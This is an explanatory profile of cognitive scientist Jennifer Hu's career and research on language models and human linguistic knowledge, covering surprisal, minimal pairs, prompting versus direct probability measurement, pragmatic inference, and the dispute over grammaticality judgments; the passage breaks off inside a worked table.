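# Jennifer Hu: career and research on language in minds and machines

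## Career, collaborators and the ideas behind the research

Jennifer Hu is a cognitive scientist at Johns Hopkins University who studies how people use language and what language models know about it. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, assign a probability to each possible next piece of a given text. Much of Hu's work examines how researchers can use those probabilities, or a chatbot's written answers, to draw sound conclusions about what a model knows of grammar and meaning. In other studies, she uses the models to test explanations of how people understand each other.

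### From Harvard to Johns Hopkins

Hu entered Harvard in 2014 and graduated in 2018 with a BA in mathematics and linguistics, magna cum laude with highest honours. A CV Hu posted in late 2024 lists two research posts for 2017, one at Harvard with the computer scientist Stuart Shieber and one as a summer intern at Stanford with the linguist Christopher Potts. The Stanford internship led to Hu's first conference paper, written with Will Monroe, Andrew Jong and Potts and published in 2018. It is the earliest paper on Hu's author page in the ACL Anthology, an online archive of computational linguistics papers. The four collected "reference games" in Mandarin Chinese, in which a speaker describes one colour so that a listener can pick it out from several. They then trained a neural network on Chinese and English games together, and its Chinese descriptions were more informative than those of a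 network trained only on Chinese. Hu returned to reference games in doctoral papers of 2021 and 2022.

Hu did a doctorate at MIT from 2018 to 2023 with Roger Levy, in the Computational Psycholinguistics Laboratory. Psycholinguistics is the experimental study of how people produce and understand language. The first MIT paper on Hu's CV is about how listeners separate the sound of a struck object from the echo of the room, but from 2020 on, nearly all the work is about grammar, implied meaning or language in the brain. The National Science Foundation supported the work with a graduate fellowship in 2019 and a dissertation grant in 2021. Hu also co-chaired the student group Graduate Women at MIT from 2019 to 2021. MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences announced the defence of Hu's thesis, "Neural language models and human linguistic knowledge", for 14 April 2023. Its case studies were on learning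 syntax, inferences from what a speaker leaves unsaid, and non-literal language.

In the summer of 2022, Hu interned at the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence under Prithviraj Ammanabrolu. They co-authored a 2023 paper, led by Pei Zhou, about the role-playing game Dungeons & Dragons, in which one player, the Dungeon Master, steers the others towards a goal without directly telling them what to do. The team trained a model for that role by rewarding it when its hints matched the actions a second model predicted the players would take. Its guidance was three times as likely to have the intended effect as an ordinary text generator's.

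On 31 May 2023 Harvard's Kempner Institute, which studies natural and artificial intelligence side by side, named Hu one of its first eight research fellows (Kempner Institute, 2023). The fellowships lasted up to three years and let fellows set their own research agenda. Hu stayed for two years. In 2024 Hu won an Outstanding Paper Award at the Conference on Language Modeling, where Hu's CV lists a single paper, written with Michael Frank. That December Hu, Hermann and Mozer taught a tutorial, *Experimental Design and Analysis for AI Researchers*, at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. Hu's part was about treating a language model as an object of scientific study.

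Hu moved to Johns Hopkins as an assistant professor in July 2025. A seminar notice from MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences lists Hu as Assistant Professor of Cognitive Science and Computer Science and director of the Group for Language and Intelligence. Some of the work since then has been for wider audiences, including an October 2025 TEDxNewEngland talk, "Can AI Show Us How Language Works?", and a February 2026 encyclopedia article on how to evaluate AI models.

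### Studying models with minds, and minds with models

In a farewell profile by the Kempner Institute, Hu said the research aims at both explaining AI models with "what we know about our own minds" and "using AI models to test new theories about how human minds work".

The first direction borrows mostly method from psychology. A psychologist cannot directly observe a child's grasp of arithmetic and has to infer it from how the child does on a task. Hu's article for the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science treats language models the same way, using an old distinction between competence, the underlying ability, and performance, which is what shows up in a particular task. Performance can misrepresent competence in two ways. A model may pass by a shortcut that has little to do with the ability, or fail because the task contains an unrelated difficulty. Hu's tutorial slides illustrate the second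 case with a sum. "1 + 2" and a story about someone who owns one pedometer and two pomelos require the same arithmetic, but the story also requires reading comprehension and a decent vocabulary. Such difficulties, which are separate from the ability being tested, are called task demands.

Research in the other direction uses language models to test linguistic theories, many of which are hard to test on people at the scale of everyday language. According to the thesis abstract, researchers can measure a neural network's behaviour exactly and intervene on it, for instance by changing what it learns from. The abstract includes the caveat that language models differ from people in many ways, and its claim is therefore limited. If a model learns some piece of grammar from text alone, then statistical learning from text can be enough to produce it. This does not show whether children learn it the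 same way.

On a personal website, Hu states the question underlying the research: how do humans communicate so flexibly and effectively with limited cognitive resources? Hu also lists two goals there, understanding the human mind and advancing artificial intelligence safely. The second goal is less apparent in the publication list, as no paper on the 2024 CV has AI safety in its title. Hu's research relates to that goal through evaluation. According to the encyclopedia article, decisions about the regulation, governance and even personhood of AI systems depend on knowing what the systems can and cannot do.

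### Four collaborators

Roger Levy has been Hu's most constant collaborator. Levy studies how people use knowledge and limited mental resources to interpret language when its meaning is uncertain. MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences credits Levy with founding the world's first Computational Psycholinguistics Laboratory, at the University of California, San Diego, before moving to MIT in 2016. Levy co-wrote ten of the 17 papers on Hu's ACL Anthology page, from the 2020 grammar tests to a 2026 theoretical paper.

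Michael Frank is a psychologist at Stanford University who studies how children learn language, with a focus on large datasets from many cultures. Hu and Frank wrote the 2024 conference paper on task demands, which took over a finding from developmental psychology: the younger the child, the more an awkwardly designed test hides what the child knows. (Hu also works with a Michael Franke, whose name differs by one letter.)

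Kyle Mahowald, a linguist at the University of Texas at Austin, studies the relationship between human language and language technologies (DeMotte, 2026, *Think Inside the Boxes*). He co-wrote a 2024 paper comparing models' grammatical preferences with human judgments, as well as the theoretical paper with Levy. Siyuan Song, an Austin undergraduate whom Hu supervised in 2024, also co-wrote the theoretical paper.

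Evelina Fedorenko uses behavioural experiments and brain imaging to study how people understand and produce language, according to MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences. Fedorenko and Hu published a 2022 brain-imaging study of people producing language and a 2023 comparison of people and models on irony, hints and other non-literal speech.

### Language models, string probability and surprisal

Nearly all of Hu's papers on language models draw on a few technical ideas, the first of which is the language model itself. A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, give the example "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully ...". Most readers would expect "blue", "green" or "clear" next, not "refrigerator", and a good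 model spreads its probabilities in much the same way. It does everything else, including answering questions, by repeating this step.

Next-token probabilities also yield a probability for a whole sentence, the string probability. The rule that connects them is the chain rule, which slides from a University of Washington course write out for a sequence of words w₁ to wₙ:

P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × P(w₃ | w₁, w₂) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

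The upright bar means "given". The model scores the first word, then the second given the first, then the third given the first two, and the string's probability is the product of these scores. For example, a three-word string with invented scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 has a probability of 0.01. Each score is at most 1 and usually far lower, so long sentences get tiny probabilities even when their grammar is good.

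Tiny numbers are awkward to handle, so researchers usually convert probabilities into surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability. With base-2 logarithms, the unit is the bit. A word with probability one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and each further halving adds 1 bit. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so a string's surprisal is the sum of its words' surprisals. The three words above have surprisals of 3.32, 2.32 and 1 bit, which add up to 6.64 bits for the string.

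Surprisal is also part of a theory of human reading. Levy (2007), in *Expectation-based syntactic comprehension*, argued that the effort of understanding a sentence comes from shifting mental resources among its possible interpretations as each word arrives. Levy showed that this account is equivalent to an earlier one by John Hale, in which a word's difficulty is proportional to its surprisal in context. A word's surprisal under a language model is therefore also a prediction of how difficult people will find the word, which is a large part of why a psycholinguistics laboratory took up language models.

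### A worked example

Hu and Levy (2023) illustrate the method in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* with the opening "The keys to the cabinet". The grammatical continuation is "are", because the subject, "keys", is plural. But the word right before the verb is the singular "cabinet", so a system that looked only at neighbouring words would tend to predict "is".

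Suppose, using invented figures, that a model gives "are" a probability of 0.30 and "is" a probability of 0.05. The surprisals are then about 1.74 bits for "are" and 4.32 bits for "is". The model finds "are" six times as likely, a gap of about 2.58 bits, and it passes the test. The test only compares the two verbs, so the model isn't penalized for spreading the remaining 0.65 of probability over "were", "that", "on" and thousands of other tokens. In *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models*, Hu, Gauthier and colleagues (2020) stated their grammar tests as inequalities between surprisals that should hold if a model has learned the rule.

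Direct measurement means reading the numbers from the model's output layer without asking it a question. It also works for complete sentences. "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" and the same sentence with "is" share their first five words, so the probabilities of those words cancel in the comparison. The verbs contribute the gap of 2.58 bits, and the words after them may widen or narrow it slightly because they follow different verbs.

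### Why the comparison needs a minimal pair

A minimal pair is two sentences that differ only in the feature under test. Researchers insist on pairs because of an old objection from linguistics that probability and grammaticality are different things. Noam Chomsky's "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" was a very improbable sentence when he made it up in the 1950s, but English speakers still recognise it as grammatical. A sentence may have a low probability because its grammar is bad, because it says something strange, or merely because it contains a rare name.

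Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, make the point with a deliberately unfair comparison. "Cordelia went to the store herself" is grammatical and "He went to the store herself" is not. But people talk about some "he" far more often than about anyone called Cordelia, so a model could assign the second sentence a higher probability even if it has learned the grammar. In a fair pair, as they define it, one sentence expresses a message correctly, and the other contains a single error that makes it ungrammatical but would almost certainly be understood as an attempt at the same message.

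Exact minimal pairs are hard to construct. The older model GPT-2 gives a higher surprisal to the correct "The moons emerge" than to the faulty "The moon emerge", although the two differ by only one letter. People mostly talk about one moon, and the faulty string is easily read as a slip for "The moon emerges". The cabinet example is not quite exact either, because "The keys to the cabinet is" might be a slip for "The key to the cabinet is". Hu and colleagues accept this and treat the exact minimal pair as an ideal that real test sentences approach more or less closely.

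### Asking the model a question

A metalinguistic prompt is a question put to a model about language. For the cabinet example, Hu and Levy give the model the unfinished sentence and then ask, "What word is most likely to come next?" They again compare the probabilities of "are" and "is", this time as answers to the question. In other versions, they show the model a finished sentence and ask whether it is good English, yes or no, or show it both members of a minimal pair and ask for the number of the better one.

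A model that handled the next-word question perfectly would give the two verbs the same probabilities as before, 0.30 and 0.05. But the question changes the text before the answer, so the probabilities can change too. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that "are" now gets 0.12 and "is" gets 0.15. The model then gets subject-verb agreement wrong on this test, even though its preference after the bare words "The keys to the cabinet" has not changed.

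The gap arises because saying whether a sentence is grammatical takes more than knowing grammar. A model also has to know what "grammatical" means and be able to answer questions truthfully. Hu and colleagues suggest imagining a model whose training text never contained the word "grammatical". It could have learned the structure of English as well as any other model and still be unable to answer. A wrong answer to a metalinguistic prompt may therefore mean that the model lacks the preference, or that it has the preference but fails to report it.

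## Doctoral work at MIT on grammar, implied meaning and the brain

The first case study in Hu's thesis, on grammar, dates from 2020, and its models were tiny by today's standards.

### Learning grammar from text

In *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models*, Hu, Gauthier, Qian, Wilcox and Levy asked whether the amount of training text or the design of the model matters more for learning English syntax. They trained four types of neural network, plus a simple baseline that counts short word sequences, on newswire samples of about 1, 5, 14 and 42 million words. They then ran 34 grammar tests, which they called test suites, on each of the 20 combinations of model type and sample size.

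A suite turns a rule of grammar into a prediction about surprisal, the measure of how unexpected a word is. One suite uses sentences like "The child kicked in the chaos found her way back home". Readers stumble at "found", because until then "kicked" looks like the main verb, when it really means "who was kicked". Replacing "kicked" with "forgotten" removes most of the difficulty, since "the child forgotten" can't be read that way. So does adding "who was". The two changes give four versions:

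- The child kicked in the chaos found ...
- The child forgotten in the chaos found ...
- The child who was kicked in the chaos found ...
- The child who was forgotten in the chaos found ...

Suppose, with invented figures, that "found" has a surprisal of 12 bits in the first version and 8, 7 and 6.5 bits in the next three. A model passes only if it meets three conditions. "Found" must be less surprising after "forgotten" than after "kicked" (8 bits against 12), and less surprising with "who was kicked" than with "kicked" alone (7 against 12). Changing the verb must also make less difference when "who was" is present, because those words already make the structure clear (a drop of 0.5 bits against 4). Most suites contain 20 to 30 such sets of sentences, and the score is the share of sets that meet the whole prediction. Guessing would score about 25%.

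A model's design affected its score more than the amount of training text did, though more text also helped. The clearest case was the recurrent neural network grammar, which trains on sentences together with tree diagrams of their structure. One model trained with such trees matched the score of a model trained on about 100 times as much plain text.

Better word prediction did not guarantee better grammar either. Researchers usually measure prediction by perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns higher probability to real text. After training on 42 million words, an ordinary recurrent network (an LSTM) had a perplexity of 57, compared with about 70 for the tree-trained network, but LSTMs as a class scored clearly worse on grammar.

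Two of the strongest small-data results relied on outside resources. The tree diagrams came from an existing parser, a program that analyses sentence structure. The team's own versions of GPT-2, a design related to today's chatbots, did very well after training on 14 and 42 million words, but they used a vocabulary of word pieces from the released GPT-2, which had trained on far more text. When the team switched them to whole words, their grammar scores fell sharply.

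The finding about design also holds only for the range of sizes in the experiment. GPT-2-XL, a large off-the-shelf model trained on 40 gigabytes of web text without tree diagrams, had the best scores, more than twice as high as those of the weakest neural model. It was nearly perfect on five suites, even when irrelevant phrases separated the words that had to fit together.

Later work qualifies the earlier findings without overturning them. Yiwen Wang, Hu, Levy and Peng Qian tested Mandarin models in 2021 and found "suggestive evidence" that training on sentence structure helps in that language too, especially when text is scarce. *How much pretraining data do language models need to learn syntax?* (2021) applied the English test suites to newer models trained on up to a billion words. More text did not always help, and one model trained on 100 million words beat every model trained on a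 billion. In 2024 Hu, Levy, Mahowald and two others argued that large language models match human judgments on key grammatical constructions, a claim that other researchers dispute.

The 2020 tests also became a public tool. Gauthier, Hu and colleagues (2020) describe *SyntaxGym*, a website where linguists can write a test suite in a browser form and engineers can submit a model. The site runs each new suite on every model in its collection, and each new model on every suite. It opened with 33 suites and eight models. Researchers can also run the tests on their own computers with two command-line programs, one of which gives word-by-word surprisals for any text. Hu used SyntaxGym again in the next case study.

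### From "some" to "not all"

If Alice says "Some of the students passed the exam", most listeners conclude that not all did, although the sentence would still be true if everyone had passed. Linguists call this a scalar inference. The usual explanation is that Alice could have said "all", which would have been more informative, so listeners take "some" as a sign that "all" is false.

People draw the inference much more readily in some cases than in others. Judith Degen, a linguist at Stanford, had collected ratings for 1,363 sentences with "some" from recorded telephone calls. "I like some country music" strongly suggested "not all", while a remark about helping people "appreciate some of the things that we have here" barely did. The inference varies just as much between pairs of words. In one experiment everyone took "sometimes" to imply "not always", but only 4% took "ugly" to imply "not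 hideous".

In *Expectations over Unspoken Alternatives Predict Pragmatic Inferences*, Hu, Levy and colleagues (2023) tried to explain both kinds of variation with one mechanism. They proposed that the inference depends on how strongly the listener expects the unspoken alternative. After hearing "The movie was good", a listener is more likely to think of "amazing" than of "funny", and so should be more likely to infer that the movie was not amazing than that it was not funny.

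To estimate a listener's expectations, the team gave GPT-2 an opening such as "The elephant is big, but not" and measured the surprisal of "enormous" as the next word. They did this for 148 word pairs from four earlier experiments on people. For "some" and "all" they used BERT, which can fill a gap in the middle of a sentence. People should draw the inference more often when the stronger word has lower surprisal.

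Across word pairs, this worked in only one of the four datasets. The elephant sentence suggests a possible reason. GPT-2 assigns the highest probability to "huge", and a listener who expects "huge" has just as good a reason to conclude that the elephant is not enormous. But the surprisal of "enormous" does not capture this.

The team therefore tried a second measure, which treats the alternative as a meaning that several words could express:

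surprisal of the meaning = −log [ Σ P(a) × sim(a, s) / Σ sim(a, s) ]

Here s is the stronger word from the experiment, a stands for each of up to 1,000 candidate words, P(a) is the model's probability for a, and sim(a, s) is how similar a is to s. Suppose s is "enormous" and there are only three candidates, with invented values: "enormous" (probability 0.01, similarity 1), "huge" (probability 0.20, similarity 0.8) and "funny" (probability 0.05, similarity 0.1). By itself, "enormous" has a surprisal of 6.64 bits. The weighted average probability is about 0.092, which gives a surprisal of 3.44 bits, and most of that average comes from "huge".

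This measure predicted people's inferences in three of the four datasets, with correlations between −0.34 and −0.42, but not in the smallest experiment, which had 28 participants. For "some", each measure predicted inferences when tested separately, but only the meaning-based one still did when the analysis included both measures and the factors Degen had already identified.

A correlation of 0.4 accounts for about 16% of the variation, leaving most of it unexplained. The measure of similarity is also a rough stand-in for concepts, because it comes from patterns of word use in text. Some answers counted as scalar inferences are not. Anyone told that a movie started at 2:30 would agree that it didn't finish then, but they would be relying on what they know about movies, not on the speaker's avoidance of the word "finished". The study does make a good case against the exact word as the unit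 of comparison. An earlier paper by Hu, Levy and Schuster had also found no significant effect of the stronger word's surprisal.

### Irony, hints and jokes

For the third case study, Hu, Floyd and colleagues gave seven models a set of multiple-choice questions that 374 people had also answered (*A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models*, 2022). The questions covered white lies, indirect requests, irony, metaphor, humour, evasive or otherwise uncooperative replies, and whether two sentences form a coherent story. The team included Fedorenko and the MIT psycholinguist Edward Gibson.

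In one item, two children are fighting in the back of a car and their father says, "Oh, it is so pleasant here." The right answer is that he does not want to listen to the arguments. The wrong answers are a literal reading (he enjoys the fighting) and two distractors, one of them about the air conditioning. Because the wrong answers reflect different kinds of error, the researchers could see how a model failed as well as how often.

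Models with fewer than a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, did no better than guessing. The largest did well, and on some tasks they came close to human performance. When the best model, OpenAI's text-davinci-002, a forerunner of ChatGPT, was wrong, it mostly chose the literal answer, which was also people's most common mistake. Models were weakest on humour, irony and uncooperative replies, and text-davinci-002 picked the right punchline only 55% of the time. All three involve someone breaking an expectation, for instance by saying the opposite of what they believe. Hu and colleagues suggested that the models may not represent the social expectations that people bring to a conversation.

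They also looked for signs of how the models reached their answers. Removing the background story hurt the performance of people and models in similar ways, most of all on irony. Scrambling the words in the story hurt the models surprisingly little, except on metaphor. A model that still does well on a scrambled story may be relying more on individual words, such as "fighting" next to "pleasant", than on what happened. The researchers did not test people on the scrambled stories. They left open whether the models have some rough version of theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs and wishes to others, or rely on simpler cues.

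### Two follow-ups from 2026

Picking the right interpretation from a list is easier than acting on it unprompted. *XYBench* (Yerukola, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), which Hu co-wrote, tested the harder skill with 8,115 requests that rest on a misconception. For example, a baker whose frosting keeps sliding off asks what to add to thicken it, but the real problem is that the cupcakes are still warm. A helpful reply would point this out and tell the baker to let them cool.

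The team tested five models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Between 57% and 91% of replies contained a solution to the literal request, and 33% to 71% contained one for the underlying problem, depending on the model and the source of the requests. On questions from the programming site Stack Overflow and its sister sites, the best models identified the misconception in 60% to 63% of cases, compared with 79% to 90% for human answers. But given a choice between a literal reply and one that addressed the underlying problem, the models picked the latter 56% to 84% of the time.

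Telling a model outright what the user needed made it more likely to offer the right solution, but did not reliably make it better at explaining the mistake. Yerukola and colleagues conclude that models have trouble both working out the user's intention and acting on it. They suspect that this is partly because training rewards compliance with instructions.

The human scores probably overstate people's ability somewhat. The researchers found the Stack Overflow questions by searching for threads that mentioned an "XY problem", programmers' term for this kind of mix-up, so in many of them a person had already spotted the misconception. Most of the other requests (6,272) are synthetic and have no human answers. The gap between choosing a good reply and writing one does not depend on the human scores, and it is a reason to be cautious about multiple-choice results like those of 2022.

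The other follow-up, *On Emergent Social World Models* (Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues, 2026), returns to theory of mind. The team, which included Hu and Michael Franke, compared 48 models on reasoning about other minds and on understanding implied meaning. Models that were good at one tended to be good at the other, with a correlation of 0.68. General ability could produce the same pattern, so the team also intervened inside 20 of the models.

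They borrowed the method from brain imaging. First they recorded which units in a network responded differently to two kinds of story. In one, a character holds a false belief, such as Tom thinking his keys are still in the bowl after Mia has moved them. In the other, an object, such as an outdated bus schedule, contains false information. Then they switched off the units with the largest differences, at most 1% of the total, and tested the model again. Averaged over all models and sets of stories, performance fell on both theory of mind and implied meaning, and it fell more than when they switched off an equal number of unresponsive units.

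Tsvilodub and colleagues call the evidence "suggestive", which seems right. They also predicted that the damage would impair understanding of implied meaning more than general language ability, but the data did not clearly show this. Switching off some of the same units also made the models worse at keeping track of objects in a story. The shared units may therefore partly serve to remember where things are, which false-belief stories also require.

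### Producing sentences in a brain scanner

Hu's main study of the brain appeared during the doctorate but is not one of the thesis's case studies. Neuroscientists had long linked a network of areas in the frontal and temporal lobes to understanding language, but they disagreed about the network's role in producing it. In *Precision fMRI reveals that the language-selective network supports both phrase-structure building*, Hu, Small and colleagues (2022) used functional MRI, which tracks brain activity indirectly through changes in blood flow, to scan people while they produced sentences by speaking or typing. Across three experiments, the team located the language areas separately in each participant, because their exact position varies from person to person.

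The network responded both when people had to retrieve words and when they had to build phrases, and the team found no area reserved for building phrases in production. Every language area responded more strongly when people produced language than when they understood it, which the team took as a sign that production is more demanding. The results fit the idea that speaking and understanding draw on the same store of knowledge, spread across the network, but do not prove it, since one brain area can take part in two processes that use different information.

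### How much can prediction explain?

Hu stated the thesis's conclusion more cautiously in the deposited version than in the abstract for the defence. According to the abstract, which MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences published for the defence in April 2023, "many aspects" of human linguistic knowledge may emerge from general-purpose prediction. In the deposited version, *Neural language models and human linguistic knowledge* (Hu, 2023), dated June, Hu wrote that "certain aspects" could emerge this way, while others may require specific conceptual structures and inductive biases (a learner's built-in leanings towards some patterns over others).

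The case studies fit the June version better. In the grammar study, the tree-trained network did well on little text because it learned from the trees as well as the words. In the scalar inference study, the model's predictions matched people's across word pairs only with a separate measure of similarity in meaning. In the study of non-literal language, the only model trained purely to predict the next word was a small GPT-2, and it performed at chance. The successful models had further training on varied tasks or from human feedback, but they were also much larger, so the study can't show which difference mattered.

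A more basic objection is that neural networks are general-purpose pattern finders. If a network can fit almost any regularity given enough examples, we can learn little about English from its success with the language, and even less about children. Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald call such dismissals short-sighted in *How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models* (2025). They argue that the models learn real linguistic structure and that this should change how linguists think about language.

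The objection is strong against an argument based on a single successful model, because many different learners could reach the same result. It is weaker against comparisons like the one in the 2020 study, where several models were trained on the same text and some learned more grammar than others, because the differences suggest what helped. But those models learned from newswire, while children learn from speech, among people and things they can see. Only evidence from children can show whether they rely on the same kind of help.

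## Prompting compared with probability as a measure of what models know

While Hu was finishing the thesis, many researchers stopped reading probabilities from language models and started asking the models questions. Some drew broad conclusions from the answers. The linguist Roni Katzir, for example, asked ChatGPT which of two English sentences was better formed, and used its replies to argue that language models are poor theories of human linguistic cognition.

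Hu and Levy questioned the method without taking a position on that conclusion, since a model may have learned a piece of grammar and still fail to report it when prompted.

### Four tasks, with and without a question

To find out how much this matters, they ran four experiments, each with direct measurement and three kinds of prompt.

| Task | Direct measurement | Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the last word | Probability of "wings" at the end of a sentence about butterflies | What word comes next? |
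| Choose between two words | "arrow" against "interview" after "The archer released the" | Which of these two words comes next? |
| Judge one sentence | "Every child has studied" against "Every child have studied" | Is this a good English sentence, yes or no? |
| Compare two sentences | The same two probabilities as in the row above | Which sentence is better, 1 or 2? |

For the first task they used 384 simple factual sentences that had been public since 2018, so the models might have seen them in training. They therefore added 222 news items from one week in March 2023. The grammar tasks drew on SyntaxGym and a similar collection called BLiMP.

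Of the three prompts, one was a short question directly before the sentence, another was an instruction to "a helpful writing assistant", and the third put the question after the sentence, which left more text between the sentence and the answer. The models tested were three sizes of Google's Flan-T5, from 80 million to 3 billion parameters, and three OpenAI models from the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 series.

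Measuring probabilities directly nearly always gave the best results, with a few exceptions. The smallest Flan-T5 model predicted final words best when it had an instruction. The largest did relatively well at the same task when the question came after the sentence, as did two OpenAI models when choosing between words. Prompting and direct measurement also agreed less on individual items as the task became less like predicting the next word and the prompt became less like the bare sentence.

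The single-sentence task put prompting at a slight disadvantage, because the prompted model had to judge each sentence alone while direct measurement compared both sentences in a minimal pair. When the prompt included both sentences, every model that had scored above chance improved, but direct measurement still usually did better.

Hu and Levy tried only three prompt wordings in the main experiments and gave the models no worked examples. They also left out chat models because OpenAI did not provide token probabilities for them.

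Prompting is still useful for getting open-ended answers, and for questions that are hard to turn into probabilities, such as which of two sentences is more plausible but less grammatical. It also lets linguists without much technical training test a model. Hu and Levy conclude that a wrong answer to a prompt does not establish that the model lacks the relevant knowledge.

### Competence and performance in a machine

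The distinction between competence and performance accounts for mistakes that people make because they are tired or distracted. Katzir argues that it can't account for a language model's mistakes, and writes that when models fail, "it is their competence that is at fault". A model computes the same probabilities every time it is given the same text, and extra time doesn't help it correct a mistake.

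Hu and Levy suggest that if the distinction between competence and performance applies to models at all, competence is the information in a model's string probabilities and performance is what the model does when prompted. They point out that models often correct their mistakes when the prompt includes worked examples or when they write out their reasoning before answering. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that more time and resources don't help them.

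But a model's answer to a prompt also comes from next-token probabilities, read from the same output layer, so calling only one set of these probabilities competence needs a reason. The obvious reason is that language models learn to predict text first, which is most convincing for models with no further training. Developers also train chatbots to answer questions, so it is less clear why a chatbot's answers should count as mere performance.

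Researchers can make the comparison only if they can see the probabilities. Two days before the conference accepted the paper, OpenAI removed the option to look up the probability of any chosen token in its model gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. Hu and Levy complained that such closed systems leave outside researchers with only prompting, and urged the field to develop and use open models.

### The dispute over 80 sentences

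In December 2023, Dentella, Günther and Leivada reported the kind of negative result that Hu and Levy had warned about, in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*. They asked three OpenAI models whether each of 80 sentences was grammatically correct, and repeated every question ten times. The sentences covered eight areas of grammar, and half were ungrammatical.

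The models were right 57% of the time, barely better than guessing. They answered "yes" to 74.7% of the questions, and none of them beat chance on the ungrammatical sentences. They also changed their answers when asked the same question again. Dentella and colleagues argued that someone who has learned a rule of grammar applies it consistently, and they therefore doubted claims that these models have human-like competence.

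In *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions* (2024), Hu, Mahowald and colleagues wrote a partner for each of the 80 sentences to form a minimal pair, then compared the probabilities the models assigned to the two. The models scored at or near 100% in every area except centre embedding, where clauses sit inside other clauses. An invented example is "The cake that the boy who the dog chased was delicious", which lacks a verb for the boy. People also found these sentences hard and got only 47.1% right.

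The probabilities also correlated with human judgments of individual sentences. The less surprising a sentence was relative to its partner, the more people in the original study had accepted it, with correlations of −0.74 and −0.67 for the two models in this analysis.

Hu and colleagues also objected to the answer key and the response format. The answer key marked "Gary still perhaps drives to work" as ungrammatical, but 43% of participants accepted it, and some speakers use "themselves" for one person. People had to press one of two keys, while the models could give any reply. When the models received the exact wording that people saw, the "yes" bias disappeared in three of the four. The two older models still performed near chance, but GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 scored higher than people.

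The critics replied in the same journal. In *Reply to Hu et al*, Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024) objected that people had judged sentences one at a time, while the new analysis compared the models' probabilities for pairs of sentences. Fewer than half of the sentences in the new analysis came from the original study. They also argued that if surprisal reveals grammaticality, a surprisal cut-off should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The best cut-off they found classified only 58% to 60% of the sentences correctly, about the same as the models' original scores.

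They also questioned the scoring of the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answers. In one case a model replied "I will be meeting with John and Karen C", and Hu and colleagues counted the final "C" as the answer "correct".

The objection about pairs is based on a real difference between the tests, because people can reject a bad sentence without seeing a good version of it. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) takes the opposing view that holding models to human standards without adequate justification is itself a bias. The cut-off test also has a weakness, because it used the total surprisal of each sentence, which grows with length.

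The test with identical wording avoids the dispute over pairs, but not the complaint about scoring. Leivada and colleagues quote one odd reply but don't say how many there were, so it is unclear how much such replies affect the scores. In any case, outscoring people on an answer key that Hu and colleagues themselves dispute is weak evidence that a model judges sentences as people do.

### Why weaker models suffer more

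GPT-4 handled a question that older models could not. Research on children shows a similar pattern. Babies of six to nine months look towards an object when someone names it, long before they can say the word, so a test that required speech would miss what they know. In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) predicted that demanding tests would likewise hide more of what weaker models can do than of what stronger models can do.

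They tested 13 open models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters, none of which had any training beyond text prediction. In two areas the models either had to write an answer (high demands) or had their probabilities compared across a few given answers (low demands):

- Analogical reasoning, where the model continues a pattern in a grid of digits.
- Reflective reasoning, where a tempting answer is wrong. If a chair and a coat cost $13 together and the chair costs $10 more, the coat costs $1.50, not $3.

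They compared prompting with direct measurement in two other areas, word prediction and grammar. The grammar items included the sentence pairs from the dispute with Dentella and colleagues.

When answers were either right or wrong, Hu and Frank measured the gap between the two methods in log odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers. For example, a hypothetical small model that got 50% right on the demanding test and 80% on the easier one would have a gap of 1.39. A large model that got 80% and 90% would have a gap of 0.81.

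The gap tended to shrink in all four areas as models got larger. This trend was statistically significant for analogies, word prediction and, narrowly, grammar (p = 0.046), but not for reflective reasoning. Larger models were not generally better at reflective reasoning, because they strongly favoured the tempting answer. The Pythia family of models was also an exception, with gaps that stayed fairly flat on several tasks.

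Hu and Frank then tested one model, OLMo 7B, on analogies and word prediction at ten stages of its training. The less demanding tests revealed its abilities earlier. A claim that an ability "emerges" at a certain model size or stage of training may therefore partly reflect the choice of test.

The reasoning tasks are the weaker evidence. A model that can't do the task can still pick the right answer from a short list by luck, but it will almost never write it that way. This alone would produce a large gap between the two methods in the weakest models, even if they had no hidden ability. The grammar task doesn't have this problem, because guessing scores 50% with either method. But its result was only just significant, and the Pythia and OLMo models hardly improved with size.

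### If probability is not grammaticality

None of this answered the critics' question about the cut-off, which was why models' probabilities fail to separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones if the models know grammar. In *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, Hu and colleagues replied that this failure is to be expected, given how text is produced.

In their account, a writer starts with a message and usually expresses it correctly, but sometimes makes an error. The probability of a string s is then

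P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) × P(g | m) × P(m)

where m is a message, g records whether the writer expressed it without error, and the sum runs over all messages and both values of g. They assume that each message has one correct wording, that errors are rare, and that a faulty sentence usually stays close to the correct one. For a minimal pair, the formula then reduces to two approximations:

log P(correct) ≈ log P(m)

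log P(faulty) ≈ log P(m) + log ε + log A

Here ε is the chance of an error. A, which is roughly constant across pairs, depends on how many different errors are possible and how common similar messages are. Subtracting one line from the other cancels the message term and leaves only the penalty for the error.

Suppose that an error makes a sentence a thousand times less probable, and take one common message and one rare one, again with invented figures:

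| | Correct | Faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Common message | 1 in a million | 1 in a billion |
| Rare message | 1 in a trillion | 1 in a quadrillion |

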